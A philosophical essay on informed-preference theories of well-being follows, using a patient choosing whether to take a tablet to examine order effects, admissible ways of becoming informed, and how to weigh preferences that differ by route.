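Brandt applied the rule to things people want for their own sake. He also excluded other people's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation from the procedure. Any of these could bring in somebody's values, and he wanted only facts and logic to affect the result.

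Brandt's standard excludes much of what happens to Ana. Her doctor has prestige, a soothing voice and probably a view about whether the tablet is "well worth taking". Her friend is likely to call the tablet marvellous or dreadful. The leaflet comes closest to what Brandt wanted, but reading it once is not enough, and he gives no reason why the benefit should come before the risk. A second leaflet could put the risk first in equally neutral words.

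Perhaps repetition would make the order irrelevant. We can check this in the toy model from earlier, where w is the weight Ana gives to avoiding the illness. Reading the benefit figure moves w part of the way to 1, and reading the risk figure moves it part of the way to 0. She starts with w at 0.5 and accepts if it ends above 0.5. Suppose she alternates between the two figures many times.

| Fraction moved by successive presentations | Benefit first | Risk first |
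|---|---|---|
| 1/2 every time | swings between about 0.67 and 0.33 | swings between about 0.33 and 0.67 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 ... | settles at 0.5 | settles at 0.5 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 ... | settles at about 0.58 | settles at about 0.42 |

If every presentation affects Ana equally, she never settles, and her choice depends on which figure she considered last. If the effect weakens slowly with repetition, as in the second row, the order stops mattering and she ends up indifferent. If it weakens quickly, the first figure has a permanent advantage, so she accepts if she started with the benefit and declines if she started with the risk. Repetition can remove route dependence, but only for people whose reactions fade slowly, and nobody has measured how quickly Ana's fade.

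If Ana could end up either accepting or declining after the procedure, Brandt's rule has the odd consequence that either choice could be rational. When Brandt called a desire rational, he meant only that it is not irrational to have it, and he added that it need not be irrational to lack it. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a preference is open to criticism, but it isn't enough to determine whether the tablet is good for her.

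The rule also counts desires as rational if facts can't change them. Brandt accepted that a desire might be learned so firmly in childhood that nothing would extinguish it, and that it would then be rational. Sennett considers this a serious mistake. A man who eats compulsively while fully aware of the danger would have a rational desire to do so, and so would an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job and his family. Sennett suggests instead dividing desires into three groups: irrational ones, which the procedure would alter; rational ones, which it would create or strengthen; and non-rational ones, which it would leave as they were. If Ana has had a horror of tablets since she was four and no figures change it, we could then call her horror non-rational, treating it as neither a mistake nor a considered judgement.

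Repetition can change a person's desires without improving their reasoning. By the fiftieth time Ana pictures the side effect, she may just be bored with it. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Adrian Piper objects more generally that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation, and that his procedure separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational from irrational ones. The objection is convincing when repetition merely dulls a reaction, but less so when it corrects an exaggerated one, for example if Ana keeps noticing that the side effect she dreads is rare.

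Brandt's procedure also relies on counterfactuals, since Ana has not gone through it. He wanted to keep his account tied to reality, so he counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure "would actually diminish it". In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper replies that the word "would" means Brandt is still describing what is merely conceivable. This goes too far, because we can conceive of things happening to Ana that would not happen. But finding out what would happen is difficult. Brandt relied on research into real therapies, which often include the influences he removed. Evidence that people change when a therapist they trust helps them relax may not tell us much about what Ana would want after going over two figures by herself.

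### The same fact in different words

Suppose the tablet causes the side effect in two of every thousand people who take it. Ana could think of those two people or of the 998 others. She could look at a page of a thousand dots with two coloured red, or at a photograph of one of the two people in a hospital bed. All of these are accurate, but the photograph may well put her off the tablet while the page of dots reassures her.

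Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects to Brandt on this ground. Different ways of representing the same facts can affect people's desires differently, so telling someone to represent the facts does not determine what she will want afterwards. Brandt asks for an ideally vivid representation, which seems to favour the photograph, but a vivid picture of a rare harm does not show how rare it is. If we always chose the most vivid picture, any treatment with a gruesome enough side effect would look bad, however rare the side effect was.

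We could show Ana every representation, but then we would have to decide how many photographs and how many pages of dots to include, and in what order. A better idea is to make the pictures proportional to the risk. Ana would see a thousand portraits, two of them of people with the side effect, and spend the same time on each. The rationale is that each person she might turn out to be gets equal attention. People could still disagree about whether a small chance of something terrible deserves more of her attention than its probability suggests. That is a disagreement about what to prefer, and using the proportional rule means taking a side in it.

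### Imagining both lives

Perhaps the words and pictures matter only because Ana can't yet imagine the outcomes properly. David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a paper he first published in 1989, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. The ideal conditions, on his account, are those of the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance. His theory reduces facts about value to facts about the psychology of some group, "us". If we narrow the group to one woman and ask about preferences, we get this rule:

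Ana's informed preference is the one she would be disposed to have if she had imagined, as fully as possible, life with and without the tablet.

The rule works well for a patient who has never been seriously ill and dismisses a large benefit because he has little sense of what illness is like. Imagining months of pain would correct that, whether he started from a leaflet, a novel or a conversation. The rule also makes Velleman's objection less pressing, because it treats a description only as a means to imagining the outcome, and different descriptions might lead to the same result.

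But however vividly Ana imagines the illness and the side effect, she still has to decide how much each small probability matters. She also has to imagine one of them first, and "fullest" describes only how well she must know the two lives by the end, not the order in which she gets to know them. If the one she imagines last always stays with her more strongly, she is disposed to accept after imagining them in one order and to decline after imagining them in the other, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between these dispositions.

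We could require her to keep both lives equally clear in her mind at the end. That would remove any difference caused by one memory being fresher. It would not help if imagining the side effect first had changed how much she cared about avoiding it.

### Keeping bad influences out

Instead of describing one good way to learn, a rule could exclude the bad ways. Nobody thinks that hitting Ana on the head is a way to inform her, even if she wakes up wanting the tablet. Speeches and books are harder to classify, because they can inform people and manipulate them at the same time. Carlsmith considers a test that he discussed with the researcher Carl Shulman:

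A change of preference is suspect if the method of persuasion would have worked whatever its content.

An orator who could persuade people of anything fails this test. To apply the test to Ana's doctor, we imagine the same consultation with different figures. If the same warm voice would have led Ana to accept a tablet with no benefit and a large risk, the figures did not persuade her and we should discount the result.

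In the toy model, however, both of Ana's routes pass the test. Her w is 0.375 after the leaflet and 0.625 after the consultation, so with a threshold of 0.5 she declines after the leaflet and accepts after the consultation. If a much smaller benefit raised the threshold to 0.7, she would decline either way, and if a much larger benefit lowered it to 0.3, she would accept either way. Her choice therefore depends on the figures whichever route she takes. The order also matters, but only when the benefit and the risk are fairly evenly matched. The test catches persuasion that ignores the facts altogether, but Ana's problem is that the order affects her as well as the facts.

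Some attachments that most people are happy to keep also fail the test. Carlsmith notes that you would have loved a different home town if you had grown up there, and a different family if it had brought you up. In science we would distrust a method that could have led us to any conclusion, because its results would not depend on what is true. That reason does not apply here if there is no truth about what to love apart from our own attitudes.

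Carlsmith's example of an egoist novel shows a limit of the test. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, and it regularly turns its readers into egoists. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. A cookery book with the same cover would not, so the novel's content causes the change, and the novel passes the test. But it is still unclear whether reading it would show you a better way to live or brainwash you. Afterwards you would say it had shown you a better way, but we would expect you to say that in either case.

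His other example is a machine that gives people blissful experiences. Those who use it regularly come to regard it as the highest good, because their brains receive such a strong reward signal. The signal differs only in strength from those from travel, good food or love. Suppose you now care about many things more than pleasure. If you refused to try the machine, you might not know what you were missing. Trying it would show you, but might also make you addicted. Lewis's standard makes the difficulty worse, because imagining the bliss fully enough might have the same effect as feeling it.

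A different test looks at whether the person can see what is happening to her. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call for research on how AI systems change what people prefer, and they discuss people's preferences about how their preferences form. They report an argument by Colburn that subliminal influences interfere with a person's autonomy, because she can't correctly understand why she has the resulting preference. Learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable on this view. As a rule for Ana:

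A route is inadmissible if it changes her preferences by a process of which she is unaware.

This excludes hidden advertising, but it may also exclude everything else in Ana's case. People seldom know when the order of two figures has influenced them. If Ana doesn't know, the leaflet and the consultation are both inadmissible, and we have no route left. We could tell her about order effects before she starts, which seems a good idea anyway, but she would then be on a new route, and we can't tell from her story what she would choose at the end of it. The egoist novel and the bliss machine can still be admissible, since you could know exactly how each would affect you before you agreed to it.

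### Letting Ana choose

All these rules need a reason for counting some conditions as improvements. Carlsmith asks why we should consult people in a cool hour rather than a hot one, and what could make an influence a bias if there is no independent truth for it to lead us away from. Franklin and colleagues point out that requirements such as calm and time to think are themselves preferences about preferences. Some people feel that what they truly want comes out in the more emotional parts of their lives, and Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. It is natural, then, to let the person decide how she should become informed:

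A route is admissible if Ana, as she is now, accepts it as a way of forming her preferences.

Yudkowsky includes this idea in his proposal with the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Before working out what Fred would want, the AI has to ask which of his desires Fred wants it to consider. In one example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and would be horrified by his plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the plan out of what Fred would want. He treats social influences similarly and suggests that people's extrapolated wishes might exclude some of them, such as the most appealing trash-talk television.

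Ana's own preference about how to learn could settle the matter. If she says, "I'd rather hear medical news from my doctor, and I don't want frightening pictures to decide it for me," then we count the consultation and exclude the leaflet with its photograph, so her informed preference is to accept. We also have a reason for choosing the consultation: she wants to make up her mind that way, regardless of where the leaflet was lying.

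Carlsmith raises three problems for rules of this kind. The first is that a person's attitudes to ways of learning can conflict. Ana may trust her doctor and also hate being talked into things. We can't resolve the conflict by using the method she prefers, because her preferences about methods are what conflict. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to settle the disagreement by voting under the best system. If we press Ana to choose, her answer may depend on the weather, her breakfast or what she has been reading. Such circumstances then affect which way of learning she chooses, just as the way of learning affects what she ends up preferring. She might choose the doctor after reading about a clever diagnosis, and the leaflet after reading about a medical scandal.

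A person's attitudes toward ways of learning can also be mistaken. Ana may trust her doctor without knowing that the manufacturer pays him for each prescription. Other people might willingly look at a pattern of pixels that would scramble their values, or choose a way of thinking that shuts out new facts early and leaves them permanently deceived. If their present attitudes are the final test, none of them can be mistaken about how to become informed. But people do criticize their own methods. Someone who has always trusted careful argument may learn that following it would lead her to give up something she cherishes, and take this as a reason to doubt the argument or the method.

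Finally, it is unclear why preferences about ways of learning should take priority over other preferences. Ana may only slightly prefer to hear the news from her doctor, but strongly dread the side effect. If the consultation would remove that dread, the rule lets a weak preference about how she learns override a strong one about what happens to her body. Franklin and colleagues similarly warn that a weak preference about preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

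This last problem has a fairly good reply. A club's rules of procedure decide which motions pass, even though members care far more about the motions than the rules. The rules have authority because of their function, not because of how strongly members feel about them. Ana's views about how to decide might have authority for the same reason. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the members adopted their rules before the dispute began and agreed to follow them. Most patients have never adopted a procedure for forming preferences. If Ana mentions one only when her brother asks, it may be just another passing preference.

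### Asking a wiser Ana

Asking which route Ana would choose if she were better informed doesn't fully deal with mistaken attitudes, because "if she were better informed" is the kind of antecedent we were trying to make precise. She would presumably stop trusting the doctor if she knew about the payments, but to say which route she would choose, we first need to say how she learns about routes. If we say that she learns in whatever way she would choose if she were better informed about that, our answer is circular.

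We can break the circle by stopping somewhere. For example, we might ask what ten copies of Ana would choose after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. Carlsmith finds that we can think of a better version of each such proposal. A hundred copies would catch mistakes that ten would miss, and a further panel could check the checkers. In practice, we can stop when further improvement isn't worth the trouble. But a stopping point is harder to defend if the result is supposed to define what is good for Ana, since a slightly longer process might have given a different answer.

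Yudkowsky's clause "as we wish" seems to appeal to present attitudes, but it also depends on hypothetical ones. He explains that a person's volition should include only what she *would* want it to include, and that the procedure should be consistent under reflection. He also allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself, so it can correct some of its early mistakes. However, which mistakes it corrects may depend on where it starts, and two very different procedures could each meet its own standards.

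The same trouble affects a simpler rule that needs no infinite panel:

A route is admissible if the person who results from it approves of it.

Ana would approve of either way of learning afterward. She would approve of the consultation because her doctor explained everything clearly, or of the leaflet because nobody tried to influence her. The converted egoist likewise approves of the novel. Carlsmith adds that if he could brainwash you into wanting nothing but paperclips, he could probably make you regard the brainwashing as the moment you understood what matters. You would also have a reason to be grateful for it, since it would lead to more paperclips.

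A stricter test would also require approval from people on other routes. The brainwashed paperclip enthusiast approves of her brainwashing, but the Ana who read the leaflet and the Ana who saw the doctor would both be appalled by it. This test excludes brainwashing, provided brainwashed people don't get a vote on everyone else's route. Excluding their votes requires an initial list of respectable routes, which we can't get from self-approval.

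### What her present standards rule out

The actual Ana can supply much of that list. She may not know the best way to learn about a tablet, but she knows plenty of bad ones. She would object to false figures, threats, drugs slipped into her tea, and the man who shouts statistics in the street. So we could use her present standards only to exclude routes:

A way of learning does not count if it is unacceptable by Ana's present standards. She may revise those standards when she learns something about that way of learning that is relevant under them.

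This version avoids much of the trouble with letting her choose. Someone with conflicting attitudes can still be clear about what to reject. Carlsmith observes that a group can be unsure which voting procedure to use and yet unanimously reject one that makes everyone lose horribly. Likewise, Ana may both trust her doctor and hate persuasion, but either attitude gives her a reason to object to threats. The rule also allows for ordinary mistakes. When she hears about the payments for prescriptions, she can reject that doctor by a standard she already has, that advisers should not profit from her decision. This doesn't require working out what she would think after a thousand years of reflection.

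Her standards may still be bad. If she condemned every source that contradicted her, the rule would exclude every way she could learn anything. We could then fairly say either that she has no informed preference by her own standards or that we are no longer willing to go by those standards. If we say the second, we are relying on a value of our own, and we should admit that instead of calling it a neutral part of being informed.

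A reader who replied to Carlsmith suggests that people with firm convictions might defer only to ways of reflecting that they expect to leave those convictions largely intact, and use those ways to settle what they are still unsure about. An altruist could use this rule to reject the egoist novel. This protects him from being brainwashed, but he also misses whatever the novel could have taught him. How much he should worry about that depends partly on how sure he was before anyone mentioned the novel.

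For some patients, excluding bad routes is enough. Suppose Ben would accept the tablet after reading the leaflet, seeing the doctor or talking to a friend, and would decline only if someone shouted at him about it. His standards exclude the shouting, and the remaining routes all lead to the same preference, so nobody has to decide which is best. Ana could also exclude the shouting, have the leaflet printed without its photograph, and have the doctor replaced by one who takes no payments. If she still declined after learning the benefit first and accepted after learning the risk first, her standards would not settle which preference counts, because she objects to neither order.

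## What follows when the routes disagree

Suppose Ana has applied her standards and three routes remain: the leaflet, now without its photograph; the doctor, who takes no payments; and her friend, who has promised not to exaggerate. If Ana comes to know both figures, there is a 60 per cent chance that she learns them from the leaflet, 30 per cent from the doctor and 10 per cent from her friend. After reading the leaflet she would prefer declining by a margin of 1, and after either conversation she would prefer accepting by a margin of 3.

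Her brother could use these numbers in several ways.

| Rule | Answer | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the closest route | decline, if the leaflet is closest | a standard of closeness |
| Require every route to agree | none | a list of admissible routes |
| Give the chances | 60 per cent decline, 40 per cent accept | the chance of each route |
| Weigh strength by chance | accept | the chances, and one scale for all the strengths |

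The calculation behind the last row is

0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6,

where a positive total favours accepting.

The closest-route rule ignores two of the three routes, so the answer would still be "decline" if the leaflet barely put Ana off and both conversations convinced her completely. A pharmacist can use the chances to order tablets for four patients in ten, but they aren't yet enough for Ana's brother, who has to choose one option for her.

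The weighted sum uses all the information, but its result depends on how likely each route is. It favours accepting only while the leaflet's chance is below 75 per cent. If the doctor's phone line failed and that chance rose to 80 per cent, the total would be 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, and by this method Ana's brother should decline for her. This makes sense if Ana is about to learn the figures and he has to decide before he knows how she will learn them, since he can use the chances to judge which preference she will probably have when she lives with his decision. If she is never going to learn them, she will form neither preference, and it is hard to see why a failed phone line should change his decision.

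He could instead give each route equal weight, but then the result would depend on how he counted the routes. If both margins were 1, the two conversations would outweigh the leaflet. If he counted talking to someone as a single route, there would be a tie. If he then also counted large-print and small-print leaflets separately, declining would win.

### Comparing how strongly she would feel

The sum also assumes that the 3 and the 1 are on the same scale. A utility function represents a person's preferences only up to a choice of unit and zero, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both represent temperature. We could therefore take the conversation after which Ana would prefer to accept, divide all her utilities after it by three, and still represent the same preferences. Her margin for accepting would become 1, and the total would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the recommendation would change even though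 nothing about Ana had.

Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, faces this problem with people whose values change over time. Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. With her present values she would find police work frustrating, but she expects that police training would make her value conformity more, and then the job would suit her. Pettigrew proposes that she use her present beliefs together with a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves:

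U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + ... + αₙUₙ,

where the weights α add up to 1. Averaging makes no sense unless the selves' utilities are comparable.

A simple way to make them comparable is to give each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 1. Pettigrew's counterexample is a man who keeps imagining worse nightmares. Suppose his best outcome is at 100, his worst is at 0 and a lemon ice cream is at 50, so the ice cream scores 0.5. If he then imagines something at −100, the ice cream scores 150/200 = 0.75, but having a horrible thought can't make it more valuable to him. The rule would distort Ana's case too. If the leaflet described a dreadful side effect she had never imagined, her range would stretch, and all her other preferences would look weaker even though she cared about everything else as much as before.

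In Harsanyi's method for comparing different people, a judge imagines herself in each person's place and considers, for example, whether she would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another. Pettigrew doubts that we can always do this even with our own future selves, since someone without children may not be able to imagine accurately how she would feel as a parent. Ana's selves are much more alike than that, but the Ana who compares them will herself have learned the figures in some particular way, or not at all.

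Pettigrew's own solution uses judgements about how much a valuation has changed. Aneri may be able to compare the change in how much she values an outcome with a familiar difference, such as how much she prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Two suitable judgements of this kind fix both the unit and the zero. She therefore doesn't need a complete outcome that she values equally before and after joining the police, which she may not be able to find because every complete outcome includes her job.

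Ana's brother only needs a common unit, because if one of Ana's selves rates everything 10 points higher, both options gain 10 and her margin stays the same. For that unit, he could look for something the routes don't affect. Perhaps after the leaflet she would sit in a waiting room for one hour to be excused from the tablet, and after a conversation she would sit there for three hours to get it. If an hour there is equally tedious to her in both cases, the margins are 1 and 3. These figures don't need to be exact, because with these chances accepting comes out better whenever her preference after a conversation is more than one and a half times as strong as it is after the leaflet.

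This assumption is reasonable for two ways of hearing two figures, though a kind doctor might also make her more patient. It is much less reasonable for the judge who had lived as both a soldier and a pacifist, because almost everything the soldier and the pacifist care about may have changed.

### Waiting for every route to agree

We can avoid these comparisons by acting only on preferences that all the routes support. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have a rule of this kind for choices that vary with circumstances. As Fumagalli explains, one option is unambiguously better than another for a person if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices between them vary, it is indeterminate which is better for her, unless some of those choices can be shown to be mistakes. Requiring all the routes to agree resembles supervaluationism, which counts a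 statement as true only if it is true on every admissible interpretation.

This rule doesn't settle the choice about Ana's tablet as it stands, but it may settle closely related choices. Suppose she would pay up to £30 a month for the tablet after either conversation, but after the leaflet would take it only if she were paid at least £10 a month. Then she would decline it on every route if it cost £40 a month, and accept it on every route if a health insurer offered her £15 a month to take it. Fumagalli thinks we can often set plausible upper and lower limits on what something is worth to a person in such cases, even if we can't find an exact value. For Ana, the limits are −£10 and £30 a month.

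The exception for mistakes can also settle a disagreement between routes. For Bernheim, a person makes a mistake when her choice rests on a description of the options that conflicts with the information she has, and she would have chosen differently without that error. If Ana had misread "2 in 1,000" in the leaflet as 2 in 100, her brother could discover this by asking her a factual question. He could then set her refusal aside, and the remaining routes would agree on accepting. But Ana would answer every such question correctly after each of the three routes, so he can't set her refusal aside on this ground.

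The rule is very cautious because a single dissenting route is enough to block a verdict. Suppose Ana would accept eagerly on ninety-nine routes and barely decline on the hundredth. The rule would give her brother no more help than if the routes had split evenly. Bernheim concedes that his approach may not be very discerning where people's choices are generally inconsistent.

A less strict rule would let the brother reach a verdict in lopsided cases even if he is unsure about the scale. He might think that Ana's preference after a conversation is between one and nine times as strong as her preference after the leaflet. With the original chances, the total could be anywhere from 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 = −0.2 to 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 = 3, so he still has no answer. If the leaflet's chance were only 20 per cent, the total would be at least 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6, and he could accept for her without knowing the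 exact ratio. This rule takes the routes and their chances as given, but it requires only a rough comparison of strengths.

### Options with no ranking

When the routes disagree, a theorist of well-being may want to know what is true about the tablet, as well as what Ana's brother should do. One possibility is that the two options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better for Ana and they aren't equally good either.

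Taking the free tablet and declining it aren't equally good for Ana. If they were, taking it and receiving £1 a month would be better than declining. But after the leaflet she would still decline even with the £1, so the routes would still disagree. On this view, her informed preferences give a partial ranking. They rank a cheap tablet above an expensive one but don't rank either relative to going without, provided the prices stay within the limits.

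When the options are incomparable, Ana's brother may choose either, but a series of permitted choices can lead to a bad result. Suppose he signs her up for the tablet at £5 a month, cancels it, and a week later signs her up again at £10 a month. He may cancel and he may sign her up again, because neither tablet plan is ranked against going without. But Ana now pays twice as much for the same tablet, a result she would reject on every route. He can prevent this by remembering what he has turned down and refusing anything that every route ranks below it. He doesn't need to know whether the tablet is better than going without.

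A theory of well-being need not rank every pair of options, though some people will feel that it should. We don't reject a definition of baldness because it leaves some heads unclassified, and it would be surprising if the facts about a person's good were much more precise than the preferences they depend on. A complete ranking would be worth having only if we had some reason to trust the scale and weights that produced it.

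### Holding back when the answer is doubtful

Yudkowsky's proposal for a superintelligent AI has to deal with wishes that are less clear than Fred's wish for the diamond. Yudkowsky describes these wishes by their spread, muddle and distance. A wish has spread if it could turn out in more than one way. Your wishes are muddled if, for example, you would not want a banana when you got it but would complain indignantly if you didn't get it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you now. At a short distance, you would readily agree with your extrapolated wish once someone explained it. At a medium distance, you would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

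Ana's case involves spread, and it would also involve muddle if she resented the tablet whenever she had it and missed it whenever she didn't.

Yudkowsky thinks all three should weaken the case for bringing something about much faster than they weaken the case for preventing it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. This may be no reason to urge people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the young AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely.

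The asymmetry makes sense because preventing one thing usually leaves many others possible, whereas steering people towards one future rules out the rest. It is less clear how to apply it to Ana, because withholding the tablet could let her fall ill, which may be harder to undo than giving it, even though withholding looks like restraint. Her brother would do better to ask which choice he could reverse. If waiting a month would barely reduce her protection, he can wait until Ana can speak for herself. If she could fall ill this week and can stop the tablet at any time, he has a better case for starting it.

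Yudkowsky gives people stricter advice than he gives the AI. He says a helpful friend should not extrapolate your wishes beyond the point where you would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. Both conversations and the leaflet lead to conclusions Ana would understand at once, so this advice gives no reason to prefer one over another. It does mean that, if her brother can ask her, he should not overrule her reply with his theory of what she would want.

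### Preferences that depend on what she chooses

So far each Ana has had a settled preference by the time her brother decides. But a person's preferences can depend on the option she takes. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) describes someone considering marriage. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that hers falls short and prefer being single. If she stays single, she will have less demanding standards and prefer being married. We can use numbers to represent how she would feel about each life, where positive numbers mean that she likes it.

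| | Feeling about the married life | Feeling about the single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

She will prefer whichever life she does not lead, which is muddle in Yudkowsky's sense. Bykvist proposes that each self should judge only the life she leads. She would rate being married at −2 if she were married, and being single at 6 if she were single. By this measure the single life is better for her, although she would spend it thinking that marriage would have been better still.

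The same approach leads Bykvist to reject an agreement rule, on which one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. If the first row of the table were changed to 0 and −2, she would prefer marriage in both rows, so by this rule marriage would be better for her. But she would feel neutral about her life if she married, and would positively like it if she stayed single. Bykvist thinks that only a life she would like while living it is good for her, so only the single life is good, and the married life can't be better than it. Any regret she would feel about staying single is already included in the 6, which is her attitude to her whole life as a single woman.

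The agreement rule can also rank options in a circle. Suppose she could live in one of three cities and would have the following preferences.

- In Athens she would rank Cairo first, Athens second and Berlin third.
- In Berlin she would rank Athens first, Berlin second and Cairo third.
- In Cairo she would rank Berlin first, Cairo second and Athens third.

If we compare two cities by asking only the selves who would live in them, Athens beats Berlin, Berlin beats Cairo and Cairo beats Athens. The agreement rule for Ana's routes avoids this cycle as long as her brother consults the same selves about every pair of options. If those selves all rank options consistently and prefer x to y and y to z, they all prefer x to z.

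Weighted sums have their own difficulty, which is that adding another possible self can reverse the result. Bykvist considers two lives and supposes that whichever of them a person led, she would rate the first at 0 and the second at 20. The second then wins by 40 to 0. But if we add a third life, in which she would rate the first at 50 and the second at 5, the totals become 50 and 45, and the first wins. Bykvist can't see why the third self should have any say about two lives she doesn't lead, if she is no better informed or more rational than the others. Something similar could happen to Ana. If a fourth admissible route had a 1 per cent chance and would leave her preferring to decline by a margin of 100, the total would become 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.01 × 100, or about −0.4, which would reverse the decision.

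If Ana's brother followed Bykvist, he would compare how she would feel about life on the tablet while taking it with how she would feel about life without it while going without. What she knows could still affect the answer, since she might feel relieved to take the tablet after talking to her doctor but dread it after reading the leaflet. He would only have to consider how she will actually learn about it, if she ever does, so a leaflet that nobody is going to read would no longer matter. But he would have to give up the idea that her informed preference between the two options settles which is better for her.

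### Whether the routes would meet

Perhaps Ana's routes disagree only because they all stop too early. If she learned enough, she might end up with the same preference wherever she started. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, and we can say what would count as evidence for it.

After the first two figures, Ana is 3 points in favour of accepting on one route and 1 point against on another, so her preferences are 4 points apart. Suppose we could give both versions of Ana more information every week and measure the gap again. It would be heading for zero if it went 4, 2, 1, 0.5, but if it went 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25, it would be heading for 2, and the two Anas might never agree. The gap would shrink every week in both cases, so we would need enough measurements to see where it was heading, not just that it had narrowed.

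We would also need to know why it narrowed. The extra information might have helped both Anas interpret the figures, as it may have helped the women in the tamoxifen experiment. But the two Anas would also come to agree if they both finished with the same persuasive doctor. To tell these explanations apart, we could repeat the test with different doctors and wording. With real patients, we would also want to test the same person several times, not just compare groups.

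Bykvist gives a reason not to expect convergence in general. Some preferences are conditional on their own persistence. A bachelor may want to marry only if he would still be glad of it as a husband, so learning that he wouldn't be glad removes the wish. Ideals don't have this condition. Someone who wants to be an honest person wants it even for a future in which she has stopped caring about honesty, so learning that she will stop caring need not change her mind. A theorist could guarantee convergence by defining ideal preferences as those that match what is objectively desirable, but then the objective facts, rather than the preferences, would determine the answer.

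Ana's routes might still lead to many of the same preferences. Carlsmith points out that very few of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. If almost all of them reject a project, that is some reason for him to reject it too, even if they disagree about all the more interesting questions.

It seems fine for Ana to bet that the routes converge, since the choice is only about one tablet and further reading would take only an afternoon. The argument for betting is that if all the routes lead to one answer, she gains by looking for it, and if they don't, every result is as good as any other, so she loses nothing. This works for someone with no settled view, but a long course of reflection might replace a person's firm convictions with an arbitrary alternative.

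### Doing without the counterfactual

All these difficulties arise because we ask what Ana would prefer in circumstances she isn't in. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, argues that we should stop asking this. On the simple theory, a person's well-being consists in getting what she actually desires. Murphy considers two reasons to turn to informed desires instead. A person's desires may rest on false beliefs, and she may lack true beliefs that would change what she wants. He concludes that neither is a principled reason to abandon the simple theory.

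Ahmed's case shows the attraction of this view. His actual desires to catch his train and spend more time at home already favour leaving at half past six, so we don't need to imagine a better-informed Ahmed. The second reason is harder to answer. Sobel supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it, but has no desire to try it. A defender of actual desires could say that after one bite Sobel would want the rest of the slice, and that this would be an actual desire too.

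Suppose the tablet lowers Ana's chance of the illness by 4 percentage points and raises her chance of the side effect by 2. As Heathwood notes, most or all desire theorists think stronger desires count for more. If her desire to avoid the illness has a strength of 10 and her desire to avoid the side effect has a strength of 15, the tablet's expected benefit is 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 and its expected harm is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3. On the simple theory, she should take it, and we can conclude this without considering a leaflet or a doctor. But if her actual desire to avoid the side effect is indefinite, with a strength somewhere between 15 and 25, the expected harm is between 0.3 and 0.5. That could be less or more than the benefit, so her actual desires don't settle whether she should take the tablet.

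David Enoch raises a more general challenge, which Sobel explains with Enoch's example of a watch. We keep a watch's battery charged because we want the watch to show the right time. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and we would not have that reason to charge the battery. According to Enoch, theorists who hold that a person's desires make things good for her are like someone whose watch determines the time. If they improve her desires to get more plausible results, they seem to assume there was already a truth about her good for those desires to match.

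Sobel replies that there is a prior truth, but it is about what the options are like, not which one is good. Researchers could run the careful ice cream test double-blind, with no view about which flavour you should like best. Enoch allows that idealization may also be justified for theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary ideas about value. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel, continues the dispute over why only some of a person's responses should count.

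Sobel's answer gives us a good reason to want Ana to be informed, but no reason to choose between two versions of her who are both responding to the tablet as it is. If the leaflet and the consultation give her equally accurate ideas of the tablet, her refusal and her acceptance have the same claim to authority.

Fumagalli's defence has a similar limit. Critics say that informed-preference theories assume a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person, whose consistent preferences we could uncover by removing the errors. Fumagalli replies that the theories need no such agent. They require accurate information and some consistency, and these conditions don't concern how a person formed her preferences. This makes the theories easier to defend, but it also means that Ana can satisfy the conditions on all three routes.

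The critics also say that we can often reconstruct a person's informed preferences in conflicting ways and have no way to choose between them. Fumagalli thinks they exaggerate. Researchers can ask people whether they would repeat a choice, test whether they understood it, and track their eyes to see which options they looked at. People who discover that their choices are circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) are often willing to revise them. And satisfying well-informed preferences tends to serve people better than satisfying ill-informed ones.

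These are convincing reasons to prefer either informed Ana to the Ana who doesn't know the figures, but they don't help us choose between the two informed Anas, who understand the tablet equally well and are each consistent. Fumagalli can accept a range of answers, since he never promised complete information or a complete ranking. But he can't treat each of her preferences as sufficient to make an option better for her, because the tablet would then be both better and worse for her than going without.

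### Preferences as evidence

Hausman's view, on which a person's preferences are evidence of what is good for her, seems to avoid this contradiction, because pieces of evidence can conflict even when there is only one fact about what is good for her. The view also offers an easy answer to Enoch. Ana's preferences can be right or wrong about what is good for her, and we inform her to make them more likely to be right.

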